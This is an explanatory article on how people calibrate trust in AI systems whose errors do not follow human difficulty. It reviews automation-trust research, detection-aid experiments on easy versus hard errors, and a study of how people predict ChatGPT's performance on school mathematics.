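# Trust in AI When Its Errors Do Not Follow Human Difficulty

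## What it means to trust a machine correctly

Psychologists and engineers who study trust in artificial intelligence (AI) examine how people decide when to depend on a machine's output, and whether they decide well. People usually rely on their experience with other people, who can generally do the easy tasks in a field if they can do the hard ones. AI systems often break that pattern. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's strongest school students. A few months later, as The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) recounts, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to get a car to a repair shop 50 metres away. They recommended walking, which would have left the car at home.

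The harm from a mistake like that depends on whether the user checks the answer. The terms for discussing this are older than chatbots.

### Trust and reliance

The idea of trusting a machine correctly comes from human factors, the branch of engineering that studies how people work with equipment such as autopilots and alarms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching a system on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly because it has given too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people left running it. Current research calls misuse over-reliance (accepting output one should have checked or refused) and disuse under-reliance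 (refusing output one should have accepted).

Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little can both cause harm. Lee and See describe an example of each in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

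Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting, checking or ignoring the machine's output. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes what the person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour separately from trust.

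A questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of what people do. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7 percent, the opposite of what one would expect. A generally trusting disposition is evidently different from over-reliance in a particular case.

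### Calibration has to hold task by task

If both too much and too little trust do damage, the aim is to calibrate trust rather than raise it. A person's trust in a system on a given task is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on that task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust.

Measuring calibration requires comparing a person's trust with the system's actual performance, but studies often measure only trust. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, for example, reports a study in which the researchers did not measure system performance and instead asked users to judge whether their own trust was well matched. A user whom a system has misled will probably misjudge this too.

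Calibration can also be good on average but poor in the cases that matter most. Lee and See therefore add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Someone with high functional specificity trusts an autopilot's altitude hold and its landing mode to different degrees, while someone with low functional specificity has one level of trust for the whole aircraft. An autopilot's modes are labelled, but a chatbot takes every question through the same text box, and nothing on the screen separates its dependable functions from its undependable ones.

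Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, criticise the common practice of measuring trust with a single global rating that isn't tied to how the system performed on the cases at hand. (XAI, or explainable AI, refers to systems that show some grounds for their output.) They had 418 people in the United Kingdom each judge 15 predictions from a program that classifies skin lesions, then compared those judgments with the program's performance on the same cases. Calibration did not improve over the series. The set of cases a participant received explained substantially more of the variation than anything the researchers had told participants beforehand. However, the trial was short and the researchers did not reveal the correct diagnoses, so the result may not apply to users who find out when the machine was wrong.

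### Two assistants with the same accuracy

A single accuracy figure leaves out a system's error profile, which is the pattern of where it fails across tasks. Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, usually measured as the share of people who get it wrong. That share depends on which people are measured. A question about depreciation schedules is hard for the general public but easy for accountants. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses both the general adult population and experts as possible baselines. An easy error is a system's failure on a task that most people would get right.

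Suppose two assistants each attempt the same 100 tasks, 50 easy for people and 50 hard, and each gets 80 right. A user checks every answer to a hard task, and checks perfectly, but accepts every answer to an easy one without checking.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks right | 49 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Hard tasks right | 31 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
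| Errors the user catches | 19 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 1 | 10 |

The user does the same work in both cases but ends up with 99 correct answers from A and 90 from B. The overall accuracy of 80 percent doesn't show this difference, because it gives the number of errors but not which tasks they occur on. Anywhere from none to all 20 errors could be among the easy tasks, which this user never checks.

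Human difficulty is a good guide to where A's errors are, but no guide to where B's are. With B, the user would have done as well, on average, by checking 50 answers picked at random. Each unchecked answer from B has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, so reducing its undetected errors to one by random checking would take about 95 checks and use up most of the labour that B appears to save.

Measures that researchers use for real systems show the same contrast. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a study of undersea threat detection, in which software marks suspicious objects for a human operator. The study defines misuse as the share of the machine's wrong calls that the operator accepts, and disuse as the share of its correct calls that the operator rejects. By these measures, the user in the example has a disuse score of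 zero with both assistants, and a misuse score of 5 percent with A and 50 percent with B. The user behaves the same way with both, so the difference in misuse comes only from the assistants' error profiles.

Whether it was unwise to accept an unchecked answer also depends on the stakes. Suppose an undetected error is twenty times as bad as having to make a check. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 5 percent. A's easy answers are wrong 2 percent of the time, so the user is right to accept them unchecked, and the one error that gets through is acceptable. B's easy answers are wrong 20 percent of the time, so the user should have checked every one. The user accepts some wrong answers from both assistants, but the policy of accepting easy answers unchecked was a mistake only with B.

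### Why the rule works with colleagues

A senior accountant has good reasons to check the hard parts of a junior's work and skim the easy ones. This user takes the same approach, so it would be unfair to call them careless.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, describe several patterns in human error. Human errors tend to come at the edge of what a person knows. They cluster, so one slip in calculus makes others likely. They also rise and fall with fatigue and distraction, in ways that other people can anticipate. People often admit when they lack knowledge, so someone who gets calculus problems wrong will also answer "I don't know" to some of them. A reviewer of human work can therefore use both the difficulty of the task and the worker's own admission of ignorance, and each covers some cases the other misses.

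The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the related point in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills. Much of ordinary life depends on this. An examiner who sets a few hard problems does not separately test the arithmetic they require, and an employer who reads the certificate trusts that the examiner was right to skip it.

According to Lee and See, trust extends beyond the performance a person has watched to the process behind it and the qualities the person attributes to the agent. Someone who sees a colleague complete a difficult proof concludes that the colleague understands the subject, and this supposed understanding justifies trust on the next, unseen task. People readily make the same inference about a machine, but it is only as good as the link between success on the hard task and success on the easy one, and in a machine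 that link may be missing.

Schneier and Sanders think it is missing in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They say that these models' errors are spread fairly evenly over the space of knowledge, and that the models state them as confidently as correct answers. This describes Assistant B with the second signal removed as well. Their essay offers only examples, though, and measurements are needed to establish how closely real systems resemble B. They also concede that some of the models' strange behavior is more human than it looks, since people too give different answers when a pollster rewords a question.

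### Moravec's paradox and the jagged frontier

People have suspected for decades that different tasks are hard for machines than for people. The best-known form of this idea is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could more easily reach adult level on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old's perception and movement. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that early reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, while robots that had to find and pick up blocks often did much worse than a six-month-old child. He argued that evolution has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and we are not very good at it in absolute terms.

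In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody ever tested the claim. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Researchers find neither kind interesting, so they discuss only the remaining tasks, where what is easy for people is bound to look hard for computers, and vice versa. The objection is strong and applies beyond robots. The repair shop story circulated because it was funny, and a collection of such stories cannot establish how often chatbots fail at easy things.

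The current vocabulary is more recent. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues reported an experiment with consultants and described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside AI's abilities and others, "seemingly similar in difficulty level", outside them. The paper circulated from September 2023 and was published in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced the related term "jagged intelligence" to a post of 25 July 2024 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who gave the example of a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the paper on consultants, replied within minutes to point out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy said it might have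 been the source.

Jaggedness now means unevenness relative to the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Morris and colleagues, who also propose an index for it, stress that people are uneven too, and that a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. Suppose that, in the example above, people score 95 percent on the easy tasks and 40 percent on the hard ones. Assistant A is then 3 points above them on easy tasks and 22 above on hard ones, while B is 15 points below on easy tasks and 40 above on hard ones. B is therefore much more jagged than A, even though B's own scores are perfectly level.

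Jaggedness also doesn't always mean errors on tasks people find easy. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025), Mollick discusses the writer Tomas Pueyo's prediction that AI will improve so quickly that its unevenness will stop mattering, because even its weakest abilities will surpass any human's. Such a system would still be jagged, but its users would have few errors on easy tasks to worry about. Mollick doubts that AI will progress this way.

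Researchers disagree about how people should decide which AI answers to check. Some argue that people engage in human projection, predicting an AI's performance from the features that predict a person's, and that this misleads them about where the AI will fail. Others argue that an AI's errors need not resemble human ones, as long as users can learn where they occur. A third view is that AI failures follow human difficulty closely enough for it to remain a fair guide to which answers need checking.

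## Experiments on trust after easy and hard errors

The view that people expect AI to find the same tasks easy or hard that humans do, and are misled by this, grew out of laboratory research on much simpler machines. In a typical experiment, a person searches images for a target while an automated aid says whether one is present. The researchers usually script the aid's answers so they can choose which images it gets wrong and see how people react to different kinds of error.

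### An aid that missed easy targets

In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked whether errors on easy tasks damage trust more than errors on difficult ones. In their first study, an automated aid sometimes missed a target, but only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others.

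An aid that misses easy targets is more useful than one that misses difficult targets, because people can see the easy ones for themselves, and this aid missed nothing on the difficult trials. Yet participants whose aid had missed easy targets trusted it less on the difficult trials, and disagreed with it more, than those whose aid had missed difficult targets. They relied too little on the aid in the trials where it could have helped them.

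In the second study, the aid made errors either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones. The errors could be misses or false alarms (reporting a target that isn't there), and both types had similar effects. Easy errors again made participants distrust the aid and disagree with it on difficult trials. This aid was more realistic, since few machines would fail on easy cases and never on hard ones. But it did make mistakes on difficult trials, which gave participants some reason to doubt it there, so the first study is better evidence that the distrust was misplaced.

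### How distrust lowered performance

Participants who had seen easy errors also performed worse overall. Madhavan and colleagues attribute this to participants lowering their decision criterion. In signal detection theory, the criterion is the amount of evidence above which a person reports a target. Images with targets give more evidence on average than empty ones, but the two overlap, so someone who lowers the criterion will find more targets and also raise more false alarms.

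How well the person can tell the two kinds of image apart is called sensitivity, written d′. It is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the criterion that gives the most correct answers, counted from the average for empty images, is

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln(P(no target) / P(target))

An aid's advice changes the probabilities that a target is present or absent. Suppose that a person has a d′ of 1 on difficult images, and that the aid is right nine times in ten when it reports no target. The best criterion is then 0.5 + ln 9, or about 2.7, so high that the person should almost never overrule the aid. Out of 100 images that the aid marks as empty, someone who follows it gets 90 right. Someone who no longer trusts it may treat a target as equally likely to be present or absent and set the criterion at 0.5. That person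 finds about 7 of the 10 targets the aid missed, but also reports targets in about 28 of the 90 empty images, and gets 69 right.

On easy images the same distrust does no harm. With a d′ of 4, a person who ignores the aid gets about 98 of the 100 right, which is more than the aid does. These numbers are invented, and the participants may not have moved their criterion this far, but the example shows why distrust reduces accuracy on difficult trials, where people are less able to see the answer themselves.

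### Equal accuracy that did not feel equal

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, measured people's impression of accuracy directly. They used sentences that people had written to describe either a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy. They first asked 54 crowd workers to classify the sentences to find out how hard each one was. All the workers correctly classified the easy sentences, such as "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too". Around 70 to 80 percent got the difficult sentences right. The workers performed close to chance on the "impossible" sentences, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

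The researchers then wrote the output of several fictitious classifiers and assigned 225 people to five conditions, 45 in each. The main comparison uses three of these conditions, with 135 people in total. The classifiers in these three conditions each labelled the same 30 sentences and got 8 wrong (73 percent accuracy), but their errors fell on different sentences. Participants accepted or rejected every label and then estimated how many had been correct.

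| Where the 8 errors fell | True accuracy | Labels participants accepted | Accuracy participants estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% |

Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that availability bias explains the differences, because obvious mistakes come to mind more readily and so count more in the final judgement. The acceptance figures suggest a simpler explanation. People who saw easy errors rejected nearly all of them, along with a few correct labels on ambiguous sentences. Their estimate of 66 percent is close to the 64 percent of labels they had accepted, so they do not seem to have lowered it further because the errors were foolish. People whose classifier failed on impossible sentences accepted 67 percent of its labels on those ten sentences, although only 20 percent were correct.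 Several participants said they accepted the label when in doubt.

A wrong label on an impossible sentence also may not be a mistake in any useful sense, since both answers are plausible. The comparison between easy and difficult errors is fairer, and it shows a 7-point gap in estimated accuracy. On a separate seven-point rating of performance, those two classifiers did not differ significantly (5.29 and 5.49). The researchers also did not tell participants whether a person or a machine had produced the labels. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people react to obvious errors in general, and perhaps not much about what they expect of machines.

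### When the person had the answer already

A task that most people find easy may still be hard for the person using the aid. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, came closer to measuring difficulty for each person by having participants answer alone before seeing any advice. The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures. Later, in each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and had to choose the one they had seen before. After this first choice, they saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. They then made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

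In trials that ended in a wrong answer, a bad recommendation lowered trust in the aid by 5.0 points on average if the participant had first chosen correctly, and by 4.2 points if the participant had also been wrong. The larger drop after a correct first choice is consistent with people resenting errors on tasks they can do, but the difference is only marginally significant (p = .07).

The comparison also mixes the effect of being right with the effect of being contradicted, because with only two pictures to choose from, a bad recommendation contradicts a participant who was right and agrees with one who was wrong. In the 5.0-point case, the participant had given up a correct answer on the aid's advice. Participants who were right and ignored the bad advice took off only 3.7 points, less than the 4.2 taken off by those who had been wrong from the start. Yang and colleagues did not test this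 difference, but it fits poorly with the idea that being able to do the task oneself makes an aid's error hard to forgive. Being persuaded to give up a correct answer may matter more than being able to do the task.

The evidence on successes is firmer. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a participant who had been wrong, and by 1.2 points when the participant had already been right. So people give an aid extra credit for help on items they find hard, but only when they find out that the aid was right. Each failure also lowered trust considerably more than a success raised it.

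### Noticing, incompetence and the perfect machine

One reason an easy error does more damage to trust is that people notice it. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to the errors of automated agents, argues that an aid's errors stand out when the task is easy for the operator. This would explain the result of Madhavan and colleagues if people also hold one overall level of trust in an aid, which Lee and See described as low functional specificity. A participant who notices every easy miss but few of the difficult ones will think the aid that makes easy misses is less accurate, and will carry that opinion into every trial.

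How obvious an error is also depends on its type. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports five experiments in which participants searched for T shapes among L shapes. Four of the experiments used mock machine outputs. Participants consistently found the model's misses harder to detect than its false alarms. In many cases, they also overlooked more of its errors when it was highly accurate overall. Warning them about specific types of error made very little difference.

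Another possibility is that people take an easy error as a sign of general incompetence and infer that an aid that misses a target in plain sight will also miss a hidden one. In a Bayesian account, this inference can be reasonable if the two abilities are in fact correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) offers some support for this explanation. Participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, and they continued to expect this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

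Experiments can separate these two explanations by making sure that people see every error. If only noticing the error matters, easy and hard errors should then reduce trust equally. If people take an easy error as a sign of incompetence, it should still reduce trust more. Yang and colleagues told participants after each trial whether their final answer was correct, which with two options also revealed whether the aid had been right. They found a small and uncertain difference between the effects of easy and hard errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, openly showed 577 people an AI tool's failures at drawing diagrams. Easy errors did not lower participants' bids to use the tool significantly more than hard errors did. Both results fit the noticing explanation somewhat better, though neither rules out a modest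 effect of perceived incompetence.

The best-known explanation is that people expect machines to perform almost without error, so an error reduces their trust in a machine more than it would reduce their trust in a person. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) called this expectation a "perfect automation schema" in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*. They used it to explain why the nearly 275 students in their three experiments said they favoured automated aids over human ones but were more likely to disuse the automated aid. Madhavan and Wiegmann later developed the idea when comparing trust in machines with trust in human advisers.

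The schema can explain why people forgive machines less than they forgive colleagues. By itself, it does not explain why an easy error should damage trust more than a hard one, because a nearly perfect machine should make neither. For that difference to arise, people would also have to feel that an easy error is further from what they expected.

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* later introduced the first questionnaire for the schema, with separate scales for high expectations and for all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which reviews that research, the two correlated only weakly, and only all-or-none thinking predicted how much trust fell after an error. Errors apparently do so much damage to trust because people believe that one fault means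 the whole machine is broken, not because they expected a lot from it. This belief is close to reading an error as a sign of general incompetence.

It is also unclear how far the schema applies to AI. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* found that it did not hold for AI support in a real-life application where AI was new. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, by contrast, applies it to ChatGPT. It illustrates this with users who trusted the chatbot's output before its invented citations became known, but does not measure their trust. People who have since read about invented citations may no longer start by assuming that the machine is perfect.

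### Obvious misses on the railway

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) is the most detailed recent replication of the easy-error effect. In each of three experiments, 33 people watched short image sequences of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI highlighted everyone it supposedly detected, and participants rated its performance from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the average rating was 95.0 when the AI missed nobody, 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight.

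Most of the drop in ratings, about 29 points, came from missing anyone at all, and missing an obvious person lowered them by about 12 more. Ratings were only around 70 even when the missed person was barely visible.

Visibility may not explain all of those 12 points. People who are hard to see are often far away, where the train might still brake in time. Müller had told participants that the AI could not assess danger, yet the position of the missed person affected ratings more than any other factor. The AI received 36.3 for missing a hard-to-see person on the tracks close to the train and 44.9 for missing an obvious one in the same position, the reverse of the usual order, although Müller did not test this difference. Timing was also a confound. In many sequences people started out small and grew larger, so a hard miss looked like late detection, whereas an obvious miss often meant losing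 someone the AI had already found.

Müller's second experiment also departs from the finding that misses and false alarms do similar harm. Participants gave ratings of 65.3 for misses and 78.8 for false alarms. The difference appeared only when the person or object was close to the train, not at medium or long distances, which again suggests that participants were judging danger. In a more neutral setting, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found no difference in trust between target-recognition aids with low and high false-alarm rates when overall reliability was the same. Misses and false alarms may affect trust equally only when they have similar consequences.

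### When losing trust helps

A loss of trust can also do some good. For *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) trained 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and it misled everyone at the end. Of those who had seen the early failure, 4.5 percent followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4 percent of the others.

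The researchers tracked trust and checking over time in the two groups that worked with the aid longest. The early failure sharply reduced trust, which never fully recovered to the level of the group that had no early failure. Participants who had seen the failure also looked at more of the information needed to verify each diagnosis (97.4 percent against 92.0 percent). Reichenbach and colleagues did not vary how easy the aid's errors were, so they did not test the easy-error effect, but their study shows that the value of distrust depends on how well a person can check the aid. These students could check it against tank levels and flow readings, whereas a doubtful user in a difficult detection task can only look again at the same unclear image.

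Checking did not always help, either. Of the 11 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, 5 had looked at all the information they needed to recognize that it was wrong.

### From detection aids to chatbots

When a detector misses an obvious target, the error is evidence about the skill it needs to find a hidden one. A chatbot's recommendation to walk to the repair shop is much weaker evidence about its algebra, so distrusting its algebra as a result is less justified. Evidence that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated suggests that many would do so anyway. The detection experiments cannot confirm this, because participants judged the aids on only one kind of task.

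The researchers also planted the errors, sometimes at very high rates. In the study by Papenmeier and colleagues, the easy-error classifier got 8 of its 10 easy sentences wrong. They acknowledge that a real system would probably spread its mistakes over all three types of sentence. Someone who sees one absurd answer among several hundred good ones has much less reason to think poorly of the system, and may not do so.

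Yang and colleagues told participants immediately whether they had been right, but a chatbot user may learn of a subtle error weeks later or never. Someone who reads an absurd answer can recognize the error without feedback. Easy errors could therefore dominate careful readers' impressions of a chatbot even more than they did in the laboratory. But the experiments also made people look at every item, which everyday users don't do. The user in the earlier example, who accepted every easy answer without checking, would have missed Assistant B's easy errors and kept trusting it.

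## The view that people judge AI by what humans find hard

The user who accepts every easy answer from Assistant B treats it like a colleague. In *Human Learning about AI*, Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people do this with AI in general, and that it predictably distorts their expectations. They call the habit human projection. Little earlier research had examined it directly. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) observed that researchers had estimated difficulty for people and for AI separately, without adequately examining the differences.

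The theory makes an assumption about how people learn about an agent's ability from its successes and failures. It also assumes that people expect whatever is hard for humans to be hard for AI too. Either assumption could be wrong even if the other is right.

### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux call their account of learning the ability model. An agent, human or machine, has a single level of ability θ in a given field. An observer doesn't know θ but does know the difficulty δ of each task. The agent's chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of standardised tests score students with models of this kind, known as item response theory. A simple one is the logistic model:

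p(θ, δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 88 percent of the time if its ability is 2 units above the difficulty, and 12 percent of the time if it is 2 units below.

The model must also reflect that some results are stronger evidence about ability than others. Success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability because weak agents rarely solve hard tasks, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability because strong agents rarely fail easy ones. Formally, for a stronger agent with ability θ′ and a weaker one with ability θ, the ratio of their success rates, p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ), must rise with difficulty δ, and so must the ratio of their failure rates, [1 − p(θ′, δ)] / [1 − p(θ, δ)].

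The inequality that Dreyfuss and Raux print for failure rates has its sign reversed by mistake. As printed, the ratio of the stronger agent's failure rate to the weaker agent's falls as tasks get harder. Failing a hard task would then be the stronger sign of low ability, which contradicts their own prediction. In the logistic model, if two agents' abilities differ by 2, the stronger one fails a very easy task only about 0.14 times as often as the weaker one. On a very hard task both nearly always fail, so the ratio is close to 1. The ratio therefore rises with difficulty, which gives the prediction they tested.

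### What one failure is worth

Suppose that a strong agent solves easy tasks with probability 0.99 and hard ones with probability 0.70, while a weak agent solves them with probability 0.80 and 0.20. An observer thinks at first that an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, and then sees it fail an easy task. A strong agent would do that 1 time in 100, and a weak one 20 times in 100. By Bayes' rule,

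P(strong | easy failure) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 0.05

P(strong | hard failure) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.80) ≈ 0.27

The observer's view of the agent also changes what they expect of it on the next hard task.

| Observed result | Chance the agent is strong | Expected success on the next hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
| Fails an easy task | 5% | 22% |
| Fails a hard task | 27% | 34% |
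| Solves an easy task | 55% | 48% |
| Solves a hard task | 78% | 59% |

This reasoning is sound when applied to a colleague. It would also explain why participants in a study by Madhavan and colleagues distrusted a detection aid on difficult trials after it had missed easy targets.

Now suppose the agent is an AI whose success does not depend on human difficulty. A strong AI solves 84.5 percent of each kind of task and a weak one solves 50 percent, which are the averages of the figures above. Any failure now cuts the chance that the AI is strong to about 24 percent, and any success raises it to about 63 percent, whichever task the observer saw. An observer who keeps using the table will be far too pessimistic after a failure on an easy task and too impressed by a success on a hard one.

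### The projection formula

How far people go wrong depends on how much they rely on human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux express this with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

A person with a λ of 1 judges the AI entirely by what people find hard, while a person with a λ of 0 knows exactly what is hard for the AI. Suppose an AI fails 20 percent of the time on each of two questions, and that 5 percent of people get the first wrong and 80 percent get the second wrong. Someone with a λ of 0.5 will estimate the AI's failure rate at 12.5 percent on the first and 50 percent on the second.

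They derive the formula by assuming that a person starts with a guess centred on human difficulty, receives noisy information about the AI, and averages the two, weighting each by its reliability. If the guess has variance V and the information has variance N, then λ = N / (N + V). People with only vague information about an AI will therefore project human difficulty onto it heavily.

Together, the ability model and the formula yield two predictions. The first is that people will expect an AI to do worse on tasks that humans find harder. The second is that they will lose more confidence in it when it fails an easy task than when it fails a hard one, and gain more when it succeeds at a hard task than when it succeeds at an easy one. Raux (2023), in *Human learning about AI performance*, registered both predictions the day before the experiment was due to start.

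### Predicting ChatGPT at school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the predictions on 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from TIMSS, an international test of school students. The questions ranged from fourth grade to high school, and a significant share were not available online, so those could not have been in ChatGPT's training data. To measure human difficulty, the researchers gave the questions to adults recruited online, and about 41 people on average answered each one. They then asked the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 each question once.

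ChatGPT answered 82 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 67 percent for people. Its errors were almost unrelated to how hard people found the questions. It missed about a fifth of them at every level of difficulty, including the easiest tenth, where people got about 95 percent right.

In the main experiment, 222 people predicted whether a randomly chosen test-taker had answered questions correctly, and 911 did the same for ChatGPT. Each participant tried ten questions and gave the percentage chance that the test-taker or ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a small payment for accuracy. Neither group knew about the other, and the researchers never mentioned how hard the questions were for people.

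For every extra percentage point of human difficulty, participants predicted a success rate 0.65 points lower for a person and 0.32 points lower for ChatGPT. They expected ChatGPT to get about 90 percent of the easiest questions right and 65 percent of the hardest, but it got about 80 percent of both.

Participants overestimated ChatGPT's chance of success by about 10 points on the easiest questions and underestimated it by about 15 points on the hardest. On average, they gave it an 80 percent chance, and it scored 82 percent, so a single overall rating of their trust would have made them look well calibrated.

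The participants who predicted other people made errors of a similar size. Since human difficulty is the share of people who fail, the true slope for a random person is −1, but the predicted slope was much shallower, at −0.65. Participants relied on difficulty too little when predicting people and too much when predicting ChatGPT. They were right about which questions people would find harder, but ChatGPT's performance hardly varied with human difficulty.

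Dreyfuss and Raux also report that participants' beliefs explained 39 percent of the variation in human performance but only 0.2 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's. The contrast is less dramatic than it looks because human performance was measured as the share of people who got each question right, while ChatGPT's was measured by single right or wrong answers. Single answers are much noisier and would be hard to predict even for someone who knew ChatGPT's true success rates.

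The slope also doesn't show why participants expected ChatGPT to struggle with hard questions. They may have pictured it as a kind of person, or they may have thought that a long calculation gives any solver more chances to make a mistake. The second belief was wrong about this chatbot on these questions, but it doesn't depend on seeing the machine as human.

### Partial projection or a higher opinion of AI

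The slope for ChatGPT was about half the slope for people, which suggests that participants relied on human difficulty when judging the AI, but less than they would when judging a person.

Dreyfuss and Raux also examine another explanation, however. In the worked example, the strong agent's success rate falls by 29 points between easy and hard tasks, and the weak agent's falls by 60. Someone who thinks an agent is probably strong will therefore expect a gentler decline, even if they project human difficulty onto it completely. Participants did think ChatGPT was better at mathematics than the average person.

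To check this, the researchers compared the most optimistic tenth of the participants who had predicted a person with everyone who had predicted ChatGPT. The slopes were then nearly the same, at −0.35 and −0.32. This comparison also has a weakness, because people who give high ratings throughout have little room for a steep slope on a scale that stops at 100. High expectations probably account for part of the difference between the slopes, but how much, and therefore the value of λ, can't be determined from these data.

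### What people concluded from one result

After their ten predictions, participants predicted whether the person or ChatGPT had correctly answered one more question, which was always hard. The researchers then revealed how the same person or ChatGPT had done on a different question, either very easy or very hard, and asked for the prediction again.

| Result revealed | Effect of each point of difficulty, predicting a person | Effect of each point of difficulty, predicting ChatGPT |
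|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.205 | +0.164 |
| Failure | +0.159 | +0.076 |

All four effects have the predicted sign. A positive number in the bottom row means that failures on harder tasks lowered expectations less. The estimates for ChatGPT imply that success on a hard task raised expectations by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, while failure on an easy task lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. For people, the corresponding differences were about 16 and 11 points.

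Successes had a larger effect than failures, but they are weaker evidence for the ability model. Participants may have raised their expectations after a hard success because the question they had to predict was also hard, a possibility that Dreyfuss and Raux mention. Similarity would have the opposite effect for failures, since failing one hard question should cast more doubt on another hard question than failing an easy one would. Easy failures still lowered expectations more, which supports the idea that people treat an easy failure as a sign of low ability, although the effect is small. More participants failed the comprehension check after seeing ChatGPT fail, and the researchers replaced them, which may have made those groups slightly different from the rest.

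The experiment asked for predictions only on hard questions because, as Raux explained in the registration, expectations for ChatGPT on easy ones were already above 90 percent and had little room to rise. It therefore did not test whether seeing an AI solve something hard makes people trust it more with something easy, as when a chatbot's success at the Mathematical Olympiad leads a user to trust its advice about the repair shop. The high expectations suggest that many people don't need to see a chatbot succeed at something hard before trusting it with easy questions.

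### A parenting chatbot that misunderstood

People might also apply human standards other than difficulty to AI, such as whether a mistake is understandable. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the user's and displays its answer. The website's staff have vetted these answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice on a different subject.

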